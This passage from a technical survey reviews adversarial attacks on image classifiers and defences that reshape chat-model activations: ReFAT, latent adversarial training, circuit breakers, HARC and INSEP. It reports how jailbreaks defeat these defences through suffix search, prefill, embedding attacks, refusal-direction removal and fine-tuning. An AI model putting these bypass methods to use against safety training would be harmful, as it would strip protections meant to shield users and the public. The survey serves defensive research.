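where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a constant changes both by the same factor. Logits of 110, 0 and −20 give −110/130, or about −0.85, and so do logits of 1.1, 0 and −0.2. The derivative with respect to the second logit is 1/130 in the first case, which is small but nowhere near the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. The loss becomes positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image.

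The plain logit gap, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, also avoids softmax saturation, although an extreme rescaling could in principle still cause trouble. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With their own version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% for cross-entropy, 49.5% for the logit gap and 48.5% for DLR. Differences on single networks were much larger, with the logit gap up to 21 points weaker than DLR as an attack and never more than 5 points stronger.

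When features form a simplex, all the wrong logits are equal at a class centre, so the DLR loss is −1 and its derivative with respect to the correct logit is zero. The first step raises one wrong logit and lowers another, which moves the features sideways. Once the wrong logits differ, later steps lower the correct one. PGD with the DLR loss still reduced the centre-loss network's accuracy to about 0.5%.

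If the gradient vanishes inside the feature map, as in the earlier tanh example, no loss on the logits can recover it. The attacker then needs larger steps, a different starting point or a method that uses no gradients.

### When one logit's gradient drowns the other

Even a logit-gap attack with no rounding errors can fail if the two logits have gradients of very different lengths. The attack follows ∇z_j − ∇z_y, which points almost exactly along −∇z_y when ∇z_y is much longer. This is called an imbalanced gradient. It is harmless if lowering z_y leads to the decision boundary, but the longer gradient may come from a small local fluctuation in the network's output that does not lead there.

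Take an input of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both starting at zero, and let

z_y = 4 + 0.5 · sin(200x₁), z_j = 5x₂

An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can succeed by moving only along x₂, which raises z_j to 5, while z_y never exceeds 4.5. But the ripple in z_y has a slope of up to 100, compared with 5 for z_j. Where the ripple is steepest, an L2 gradient step of length 0.25 moves x₂ by only 0.0125, and the rest of the step is along x₁. The attack can therefore use up its steps moving back and forth across ripples that cannot change the label.

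One remedy is to follow the two terms separately at first, for example by raising z_j alone for some steps before returning to the full gap. Trying other target classes also helps, since their gradients may be better balanced. DLR removes the common scale of the logits but does not equalise the lengths of their gradients. In the example with logits 110, 0 and −20, it gives the correct logit only 15% as much weight as the second-largest, which could help or hurt the attack depending on which gradient is misleading.

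Real networks differ in how much more accuracy they lose when an attack is targeted rather than untargeted. For the MMA network of Ding and colleagues, the untargeted DLR attack with five restarts left 50.3% accuracy, and targeting each of nine wrong classes lowered this to 41.7%. For an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, the same change lowered accuracy only from 46.0% to 44.3%. Imbalanced gradients would produce this pattern, but so would other irregularities in the loss.

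### Aiming at another class's centre

Tramèr and colleagues started their attack on the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss by dividing the logits by a constant, which lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax altogether. For each wrong class i, their attack minimised

‖h(x) − μ*_i‖²

which pulls the features straight towards the centre of that class. The network chooses the nearest centre, so the features need to get only slightly closer to μ*_i than to their own centre. With every wrong class tried in turn, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

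The simplex may explain why rescaling alone was not enough. When the features are at the centre of the correct class, the nine wrong classes are equally probable, so the cross-entropy gradient weights their centres equally. The average of those centres lies in the opposite direction from the correct one, so the gradient pushes the features towards the origin. The nearest boundary in that direction is 10 away, compared with 7.5 towards any single wrong centre. Dividing the logits by a large constant restores the gradient but keeps the nine probabilities nearly equal for longer.

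In their original evaluation, Pang and colleagues attacked their own loss and aimed at the centres of target classes, which left about a quarter of the images correctly classified after 50 steps. Tramèr and colleagues say that this evaluation contained no adaptive attack, which seems too harsh. Their own attack has nearly the same objective, and much of the difference in results probably comes from trying every class and running the optimisation more thoroughly. An adaptive attack with the right objective can therefore still make a defence look more robust than it is.

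The same idea works when a defence has no explicit class centres. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and changes the input until its features match those of the chosen image. Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on a classifier that models the distribution of a VGG network's features, and it always succeeded.

### The loss and the step size

Croce and Hein ran PGD with different losses and step sizes on the same networks, which makes it possible to tell saturation apart from other faults. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. The L∞ budget ε was 8/255, or 0.031 for the network by Atzmon and colleagues, and the entries are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

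| Network | Cross-entropy, step ε/10 | Cross-entropy, step ε/4 | Cross-entropy, step 2ε | Logit gap, step ε/10 | Logit gap, step ε/4 | Logit gap, step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Centre loss, adversarial training | 56.0% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 45.8% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 40.4% | 40.3% | 42.3% |
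| Prototype conformity | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 18.3% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

The measured robustness of a network trained with centre loss depends heavily on the loss used in the attack. PGD on cross-entropy leaves 85.7% accuracy at every step size, but PGD on the logit gap removes nearly all of it, so an attacker doesn't need to know where the class centres are. Adversarial training reduced this difference, but PGD on cross-entropy still overstates the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by more than 11 points.

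On the prototype conformity network of Mustafa and colleagues, both losses give similar results, and the step size matters most. Mustafa and colleagues tested it with steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget. With steps of that size, accuracy is still 17.0% after 100 steps, while steps of twice the budget reduce it to 4.4%. These larger steps send most pixels to the edge of the allowed range, and Croce and Hein compare the result to an informed random search. They suspect that large steps work best on networks whose loss surfaces are too irregular for ordinary gradient steps.

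A third defence by Pang and colleagues, ensemble diversity, appeared robust mainly because the original attack stopped too early. The defence trains several networks together to spread out the probabilities they assign to wrong classes. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which reduced accuracy to 26%. Fifty steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. They then used an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This left 5% accuracy, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to zero.

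### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack so that users would have no settings to tune. Two are versions of APGD, which starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. When progress stalls, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. One version raises cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

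Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The original evaluation of the remaining network used PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result.

Several of the networks came from separation or margin defences. Metric learning, as Mao and colleagues (2019) used it, trains the distances between features alongside adversarial training. Curvature regularisation, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), penalises rapid changes in the loss gradient near each image and needs no adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 results were:

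| Defence and network | Adversarial training | Budget | Clean accuracy | First claim | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss, ResNet-110 | No | L∞, 8/255 | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Centre loss, ResNet-32 | Yes | L∞, 8/255 | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Prototype conformity, ResNet-110 | Not stated | L∞, 8/255 | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Ensemble diversity, three ResNet-20s | No | L∞, 0.02 | 93.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
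| Ensemble diversity, three ResNet-20s | Yes | L∞, 0.02 | 91.2% | 34.0% | 1.0% |
| Metric learning, WideResNet-34-10 | Yes | L∞, 8/255 | 86.2% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| MMA, WideResNet-28-4 | Yes, a variant | L∞, 8/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| MMA, WideResNet-28-4 | Yes, a variant | L2, 0.5 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| Curvature regularisation, WideResNet-28-10 | No | L∞, 8/255 | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
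| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues), WideResNet-34-10 | Yes | L∞, 8/255 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

No robustness remained with the centre loss or ensemble diversity alone. Robust accuracy with prototype conformity was 0.3%, even though Mustafa and colleagues had run several checks for gradient masking and attacked their combined loss. Croce and Hein do not say whether that network was adversarially trained, but if it was, the training added almost no robustness.

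The centre loss with adversarial training kept 43.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that doesn't show that the centre loss helped. Pang and colleagues had measured 53.9% for adversarial training with ordinary cross-entropy, about one point less than with their loss, but Croce and Hein did not retest the cross-entropy version. The centre-loss version lost 11.5 points under AutoAttack, while several networks with ordinary adversarial training lost about 3 to 5. If the cross-entropy version had lost as little as those networks, it would have kept about 50%, so the centre loss may have made the network less robust.

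Adding adversarial training to a defence does not guarantee robustness. Ensemble diversity combined with adversarial training kept only 1% accuracy under adaptive attack. If the attacks used in training miss most adversarial examples, the network can learn to resist only those attacks, as happened with thermometer encoding.

The defences that collapsed used a loss that spread out the features or predictions but did not limit how far a small change in pixels could move them. Evaluations missed this problem for different reasons. PGD on cross-entropy can't test a saturated network, and an attack that ignores the added loss may never approach the weak point. Even attacks on the added loss were insufficient when they used steps that were too small or too few, or tried too few target classes.

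### Gains that survived

A network trained with curvature regularisation and no adversarial training kept 38.5% accuracy under attack, which is strong evidence that geometric regularisation can work. A smaller network trained the same way kept 33.7%. Curvature regularisation acts on how the loss responds to changes in pixels, while the centre loss sets only the positions of the features.

A penalty on the Jacobian alone also gives some robustness, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy. Gomes tested three strengths of this penalty on a ResNet-18. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 4%, 6% and 10%, compared with 0% for ordinary training, while clean accuracy fell to 77.5%, 71.0% and 63.5%. Accuracy under PGD was at most three points higher than under AutoAttack, so there was little sign of gradient masking. The results are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on only about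 200 images, but the trend is clear enough.

AutoAttack lowered MMA's originally reported robust accuracy by only 0.09 points under L2 attacks, but by 5.7 points under L∞ attacks. The L∞ drop left MMA behind TRADES, which scored 53.1% at the nearly identical budget of 0.031. The L2 result confirms that MMA enlarged real margins, although an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-50 did somewhat better, with 69.2%.

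Metric learning also lost little accuracy, and its 47.4% is 3.4 points higher than the Mądry network's result with the same architecture. This is the best result in the table for a method that separates features, but other details of training matter at least as much. A ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training reached 49.3%, and a larger network whose training stopped before it overfitted reached 53.4%. The contribution of the metric-learning term remains uncertain without a comparison between two networks that differ only in that term.

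### When fooling the classifier makes an attack easier to detect

A defence can also leave the classifier unchanged and look for signs of an attack in its activations. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector based on the observation that an attack often makes activations change sharply between just a few consecutive layers. One part of the detector reconstructs the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer, and large errors, especially at a few layers, suggest an attack. The other part applies slight, learned changes to the image and checks whether the prediction is unusually unstable. Both parts learn only from clean images.

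An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low. Yun and colleagues compared the input gradients for these two goals on 1,000 successful PGD examples. For the reconstruction score, the cosine between them had a median of −0.762 and was negative for 99.8% of the examples. A small step that makes misclassification more certain therefore usually increases the reconstruction errors.

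Opposed gradients slow an attack but do not stop it unless they point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Gradients with a cosine of −0.762 are about 140 degrees apart, so the direction halfway between them is about 70 degrees from each. Moving in that direction improves both of the attacker's goals at about 34% of the speed at which the attacker could improve either alone.

The attack results are consistent with this. Yun and colleagues attacked a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, running PGD on a weighted sum of the two goals and using BPDA where the detector had no useful derivative. They set the detection threshold so that about 5% of clean images would trigger a false alarm. Depending on the weighting, the attack failed on only 20.7% to 23.4% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly. Against an ordinary network without a detector, it would fail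 on almost none, so the conflict gives some protection, but much less than the detector's near-perfect scores against attacks that ignored it would suggest.

Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised this figure to about 93%, but the attack was the same kind of PGD, and Yun and colleagues call for stronger attacks on the detector and more restarts. They also tested SimBA, which uses no gradients, and the system resisted it on 97.6% of images. SimBA used only the classifier's outputs and did not target the detector, so this result gives little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker trying to evade detection.

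### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every weakness. They illustrate this with k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's output jumps when the set of kept activations changes, so gradients are of little use to an attacker. The defence's inventors claimed 52.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. When Croce and Hein gave Square, AutoAttack's gradient-free component, more queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

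Another objection is that AutoAttack is too strong to be realistic. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a simple detector on the frequency patterns of attacked images. On CIFAR-10, it caught every image that AutoAttack had altered at 8/255, but missed 53% of DeepFool's and 43% of C&W's. The comparison favours DeepFool and C&W because they look for the smallest perturbation, which can be tiny on an undefended network, while AutoAttack may use its whole budget. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector. The results show that a benchmark score does not measure how well an attack would do against a system with a detector, but not that images changed by 8/255 are harmless in practice.

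Tramèr and colleagues give a more basic reason why a fixed set of attacks is not enough. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they broke. The attack on the centre loss needed a new objective, the one on ensemble diversity needed more steps and a different starting point, and the one on the codeword defence needed changes to the computation itself. They conclude that an adaptive attack "cannot be automated", because someone has to work out which part of a defence matters and what the attack should optimise.

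An attack can fail because it maximises the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and found that many evaluations used losses without this property. Even a perfect optimiser can fail with such a loss, because the point that maximises it may not be an adversarial example. More steps or restarts would not fix this. A loss that worked on every earlier network can also become inconsistent when applied to a new defence.

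## Reshaping language-model activations as a defence

Several groups have tried to make chat models harder to attack by reshaping their activations. Most methods fine-tune the model so that harmful requests or harmful answers produce different activations than before, and one corrects the activations while the model runs. A model could resist every attack by refusing every request, so developers also measure how often it refuses harmless ones, usually with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

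Some defences strengthen the difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, while INSEP, a 2026 method, removes much of it. The two approaches assume different attackers, one who can only write prompts and one who also has the model's weights.

### Learning to refuse with altered activations

In most of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, removing one direction was enough to stop most refusals. Yu and colleagues therefore train a model to refuse without it, a method they call refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. For a harmful request x with a suitable refusal y, the loss is

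−p · log P(y | H(x) − R) − (1 − p) · log P(y | H(x))

H(x) stands for the activations at every layer, R is the refusal direction at every layer, and p is the probability that a training step removes it. For harmless requests, training uses the ordinary loss on a helpful answer and removes nothing. After training, the model runs normally.

This loss trains the model to base refusals on information outside the refusal direction, so that losing that direction does less damage. It doesn't require the representations of harmful and harmless requests to move closer together or further apart. The direction shifts as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Training takes little compute because they don't search for a perturbation. Each step takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 2,566 forward passes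 for a method that searches for adversarial prompts.

Yu and colleagues trained three chat models on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests. They tested the models on the four attacks from their earlier analysis and on direct removal of the refusal direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, averaged over three automated judges, and the share of XSTest requests that the model answered:

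| Model and training | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Genetic search | Human templates | Direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
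| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-7B, refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
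| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

"Refusal training" uses the same refusal data but never removes the direction, so the gap between it and ReFAT shows what the removal contributes. The gap is large for suffix search on all three models. ReFAT seems to add few refusals of harmless requests. Over-refusal may be higher on other kinds of harmless requests, because the training data included 150 XSTest examples and the test used 100 others from the same set.

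The removal test comes closest to an adaptive attack, because it targets the same direction as the defence. But ReFAT had trained the models against exactly this change. An attacker who knew about ReFAT would look for a change that the training did not cover, and, as mentioned earlier, some suffixes still worked.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for harmful changes to the activations instead of using a known direction. It works like adversarial training for images, but perturbs the activations at a hidden layer rather than the pixels. Casper and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Sheshadri and colleagues then aimed the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. Yu and colleagues found that Sheshadri's version resisted suffix search better than ReFAT but gave little protection against attacks that remove the refusal direction.

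In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how Casper's version affects that direction. They compared the original Llama-2-7B chat model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained against perturbed input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and one against perturbed activations at the fourth layer. For each model, they computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions.

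After LAT, the two leading directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. Most of the increase over the original model came from the second direction, which rose from about 5% to 20%, while the first rose only from 49% to 54%. This suggests that the representation became more compact but also more clearly two-dimensional.

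Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction and gave each model 520 harmful requests. The LAT model refused 16.9% of them, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so LAT may not have made the model weaker than the original, but it clearly did worse than embedding training. The LAT model was more robust to directions computed on the other two models. The direction computed on the LAT model reduced refusals the most in all three models.

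This simple adaptive test by outsiders shows that the attacker's direction has to come from the defended model, because a direction from the original model would have made LAT appear to protect refusal. The evidence covers one model and one way of removing the direction.

### Redirecting harmful activations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) target the activations that produce a harmful answer, instead of the request, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reason that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, and that the activations that produce it depend little on the prompt. If training disrupts those activations, the defender doesn't need to anticipate the prompt.

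Let a be the original model's activations on a harmful text and a′ those of the model in training, and let b and b′ be the same for texts on which behaviour should stay as it was. The loss is

c_s · max(0, cos(a, a′)) + c_r · ‖b − b′‖₂

The first term of the loss turns harmful activations until they are perpendicular to their original directions, and gives no reward for turning them further. The second keeps all other activations in place. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights. The loss does not steer harmful activations towards refusal, so an interrupted answer may turn into nonsense.

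The method should help most against attacks that do not change the prompt's activations, such as prefill. Zou and colleagues report that training reduced prefill's success rate from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral-7B. The average success rate over ten conditions, including one with no attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. Scores for general ability hardly changed.

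Two of the ten conditions let the attacker change internal vectors directly. In one, the attacker replaces the input embeddings with vectors that need not match any real word. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral for this attack. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to such an attack and reached 100%. Zou and colleagues had called this threat unrealistically strong, since someone who can only type prompts cannot use it. Schwinn accepts that the result may not apply to ordinary prompts, but sees it as a sign that the original claims were too optimistic. The image defences in the previous section had also failed when a better-run attack replaced a weak one. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported stronger adaptive attacks that defeated most of the published defences it tested.

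In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers on two other models for comparison with their method, harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. The method builds on the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. They found that some attacks lowered one signal and left the other in place. The harm signal often came back while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to change the response.

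HARC tries to make both signals strong whenever a request is harmful. Both directions are differences of means. The harm signal p_harm is the cosine between the harm direction and the activations at the last token of the instruction, and p_ref is the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations at the tokens that follow. The loss for a harmful request is

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

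and for a harmless one

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Training applies the same loss terms to the first 32 tokens of the answer, using two directions computed at those positions. It also trains the model to produce refusal texts and penalises changes to its answers to harmless requests. The loss is lowest when harmful activations lie within 60 degrees of both directions and harmless activations lie at least 90 degrees from both. HARC is therefore a separation method, similar to the angular-margin losses used for images.

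Despite the name, no term in this loss links the two signals, so each could reach its target without the other. The loss does not directly train the model to base its refusals on recognising harm. However, the two directions became more closely aligned in the layers that Chua and colleagues trained, so some coupling emerged indirectly.

The evaluation used four kinds of attack prompt. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the average score rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.29 does not mean that 29% of attacks succeeded. CoCoNot is a second test of over-refusal.

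| Model and training | Harm, average of four attacks | Harm, requests disguised as code | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal training | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 11.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1% | 9.4% |
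| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal training | 0.257 | 0.505 | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, circuit breakers | 0.509 | 0.392 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 0.618 | 0.688 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HARC | 0.064 | 0.242 | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, original | 0.523 | 0.632 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, HARC | 0.148 | 0.438 | 3.5% | 14.8% |

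Circuit breakers worked nearly as well as HARC on Llama but poorly on Qwen, even after Chua and colleagues lengthened the training. On the two small models, HARC reduced harm without causing many more refusals of harmless requests. Such refusals increased more in the larger models. On CoCoNot, the rate for Qwen-2.5-72B rose from 2.7% to 14.8%, although Chua and colleagues describe the larger models' over-refusal as close to the original.

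Part of HARC's effect comes from its more ordinary components, the refusal texts and the penalty on changed answers. Chua and colleagues trained versions with only these components, which lowered average harm on three of the attacks from 0.492 to 0.233 on the small Llama model and from 0.631 to 0.400 on the small Qwen model. Adding the coupling terms lowered it further, to 0.120 on Llama and 0.173 on Qwen, so they account for about 30% of the total reduction on Llama and half on Qwen. Applying the coupling terms only to the prompt or only to the answer lowered harm on Llama about as much as applying them to both.

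Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop. Before training, both models' activations on these prompts were close to those on harmless ones. The training set consisted of other kinds of harmful request, and what the models learned from them may have carried over poorly to prompts they represent as harmless. This explanation is likelier than the one Chua and colleagues give, which is that the loss gives almost no gradient because the activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions. The gradient of cos(h, v) with respect to h has length sin θ / ‖h‖, where θ is the angle between h and v, so it is largest when they are perpendicular.

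Chua and colleagues tested HARC only against prompts designed without the defence in mind. They ran no adaptive attack, and they say one is needed before anyone makes strong claims for HARC in deployment.

### Correcting activations while the model runs

A defence trained on known attacks may give little protection against others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Steering Beyond the Support* with AlphaSteer, an earlier method that adjusts activations at run time. They trained it for Mistral-7B on one family of attacks, and its harm score averaged 32.3% on five other families. Adding two of those families to the training data brought their scores below 5%, but the remaining three still averaged 29.6%.

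Chen and colleagues' own method trains on simulated attacks and needs no examples of real ones. It starts from the activations h_r of a harmful request that the model refuses and adds a vector v of fixed length R:

h_adv = h_r + R·v

The method searches for vectors that cause large, consistent changes in later layers. Many of these turn out to undo refusal. Of 128 vectors, an average of 62 per request led Llama-3-8B to give a harmful answer, and an average of 94 did the same for Mistral-7B.

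The defence itself is a small network f that gives every activation vector a score, and the chat model's weights stay as they are. When the model runs, the defence moves the activations uphill on this score in a few small steps:

h ← h + η∇f(h)

Training makes the score f higher for refused requests than for everything else. It also makes f steep around the simulated attacks and, through a heavily weighted penalty, almost flat around harmless requests. Training alternates between searching for vectors v that lead to places where f is still too flat to push the activations back and retraining f on them. The gradient ∇f can point in a different direction at each location, whereas a single refusal vector would push every request the same way.

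Chen and colleagues report attack success mostly below 5% across three models and six families of attack. The flat regions keep harmless requests from being wrongly refused, but they also limit the defence. If an attack gives a harmful request nearly the same activations as a harmless one, as the code-disguised prompts did in Chua and colleagues' experiments, f will barely change them. The search for v serves as an adaptive attack during training, but it works on activations, not prompts. Because the six families are established attacks, their success rates do not measure how well the method would work against someone who writes prompts to reach the flat regions.

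### Hiding the refusal direction

Anyone who downloads an open model can edit its weights so that the refusal direction is permanently gone. This is known as abliteration. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, defend against it by making the direction hard to find. Their method fine-tunes the model before release to lower

d = (m_U − m_S)² / (σ_U² + σ_S²)

Here m_U and m_S are the average projections of harmful and harmless requests onto the difference of means, and σ_U² and σ_S² are the variances of those projections. This is a Fisher ratio along the difference of means, the kind of quantity that separation defences are designed to increase.

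Merging the two classes could destroy refusal altogether, so the full loss has three more terms to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests, its answers to harmless ones, and its refusals under prefill. Each training step uses the harmful and harmless requests that are currently easiest to tell apart.

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and retrained several earlier defences for comparison. The table shows average harm scores from 0 to 1. The last column includes a fifth attack, a variant of the first.

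| Defence | Difference of means removed | Several directions removed | Automated search for the best edit | Prefill | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.586 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.225 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.308 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.083 |

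On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP raised wrongful refusals only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Some of the other low harm scores are misleading. For example, LAT reduced the harm score to 0.003 on the smallest Llama model, but that model then refused 86% of harmless requests.

Yu and colleagues found that ReFAT made models much more resistant to removal of the refusal direction, but here it did worse than no defence. It also did worse than no defence under prefill, which doesn't involve the refusal direction, so the retraining may have weakened refusal in general. Brugere and colleagues used each method's published settings on mostly different models. On Qwen2.5-7B, trying 100 versions of circuit breakers with different settings raised the method's overall score, which combines safety with the quality of answers, from 0.459 to 0.763. INSEP still scored higher, but the table probably underrates its rivals.

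In Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP removed the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the difference of means, but not along the Fisher direction. Before training, the difference of means ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. Afterwards it did so 48.8% of the time, about as often as guessing. The Fisher direction still separated the classes 99.9% of the time after training.

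An attacker might instead remove the Fisher direction, but this failed when Brugere and colleagues tried it. On the undefended model, removing the Fisher direction gave a harm score of 0.395, compared with 0.540 for removing the difference of means, even though the Fisher direction separates the classes slightly better. On the INSEP model, the scores were 0.036 and 0.032 respectively. The Fisher direction already separates the two classes at the undefended model's first layer, before any processing related to refusal, so it probably reflects the topic of the request.

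They also tried other adaptive attacks. Estimating the refusal direction from a different set of requests did not help the attacker, but estimating it at other token positions raised worst-case harm to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. A version of INSEP trained on five positions reduced this to 0.133. They did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new refusal direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with undefended models. That attack matters most here because it doesn't depend on the class averages that INSEP hides.

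### Two attackers, two prescriptions

Increasing the separation between harmful and harmless requests in activation space can help against one attacker and hurt against another. Suppose that harmful requests have a projection of +a on the refusal direction, harmless ones have −a, and the model refuses whenever the projection is positive. An attacker who can only write prompts, and can lower the projection by at most 3, succeeds if a is 2 but fails if a is 5, so more separation makes the model safer against this attacker.

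An attacker who has the model's weights can delete the direction, which sets every projection to zero whatever the value of a. The attacker only has to find the direction first, and greater separation makes it easier to find. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the attacker estimates the direction by averaging activations over 128 requests per class. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is typically 0.45 if a is 2 and 0.78 if a is 5. If a is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.02, and deleting the estimated direction would leave the true one almost intact.

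The model still needs some way to recognise harmful requests. Two classes can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if harmful requests lay at +5 and −5 along some axis and harmless ones near 0, the difference of means would be zero, but a network could refuse based on distance from the centre. Nobody has shown how INSEP models recognise harmful requests. The Fisher direction is enough to separate the classes, but removing it did not stop refusal.

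A company that keeps its model's weights private and serves the model only through an interface has good reason to strengthen the signals that trigger refusal. In a model that anyone can download, a strong and simple refusal signal is also an easy target for attackers who can edit the weights. Publishers of such models have to consider both these attackers and those who use adversarial prompts.

Researchers have barely tested either defence against the attacks the other is meant to stop. Brugere and colleagues used four kinds of weight edit and prefill but no adversarial prompts, so it is unclear whether INSEP makes a model more vulnerable to such prompts. Chua and colleagues excluded weight editing from their threat model, but HARC brings the harm and refusal directions closer together, which might let an attacker remove both at once.

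Attackers who have the weights can also retrain the model on harmful examples, without using directions at all. Chua and colleagues found that about 160 examples made a HARC model behave like the original again, while circuit breakers offered some resistance up to about 400. Brugere and colleagues tested this kind of attack on Llama-3.2-1B and found that after 100 training steps, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. None of the six other defences they tested did much better.
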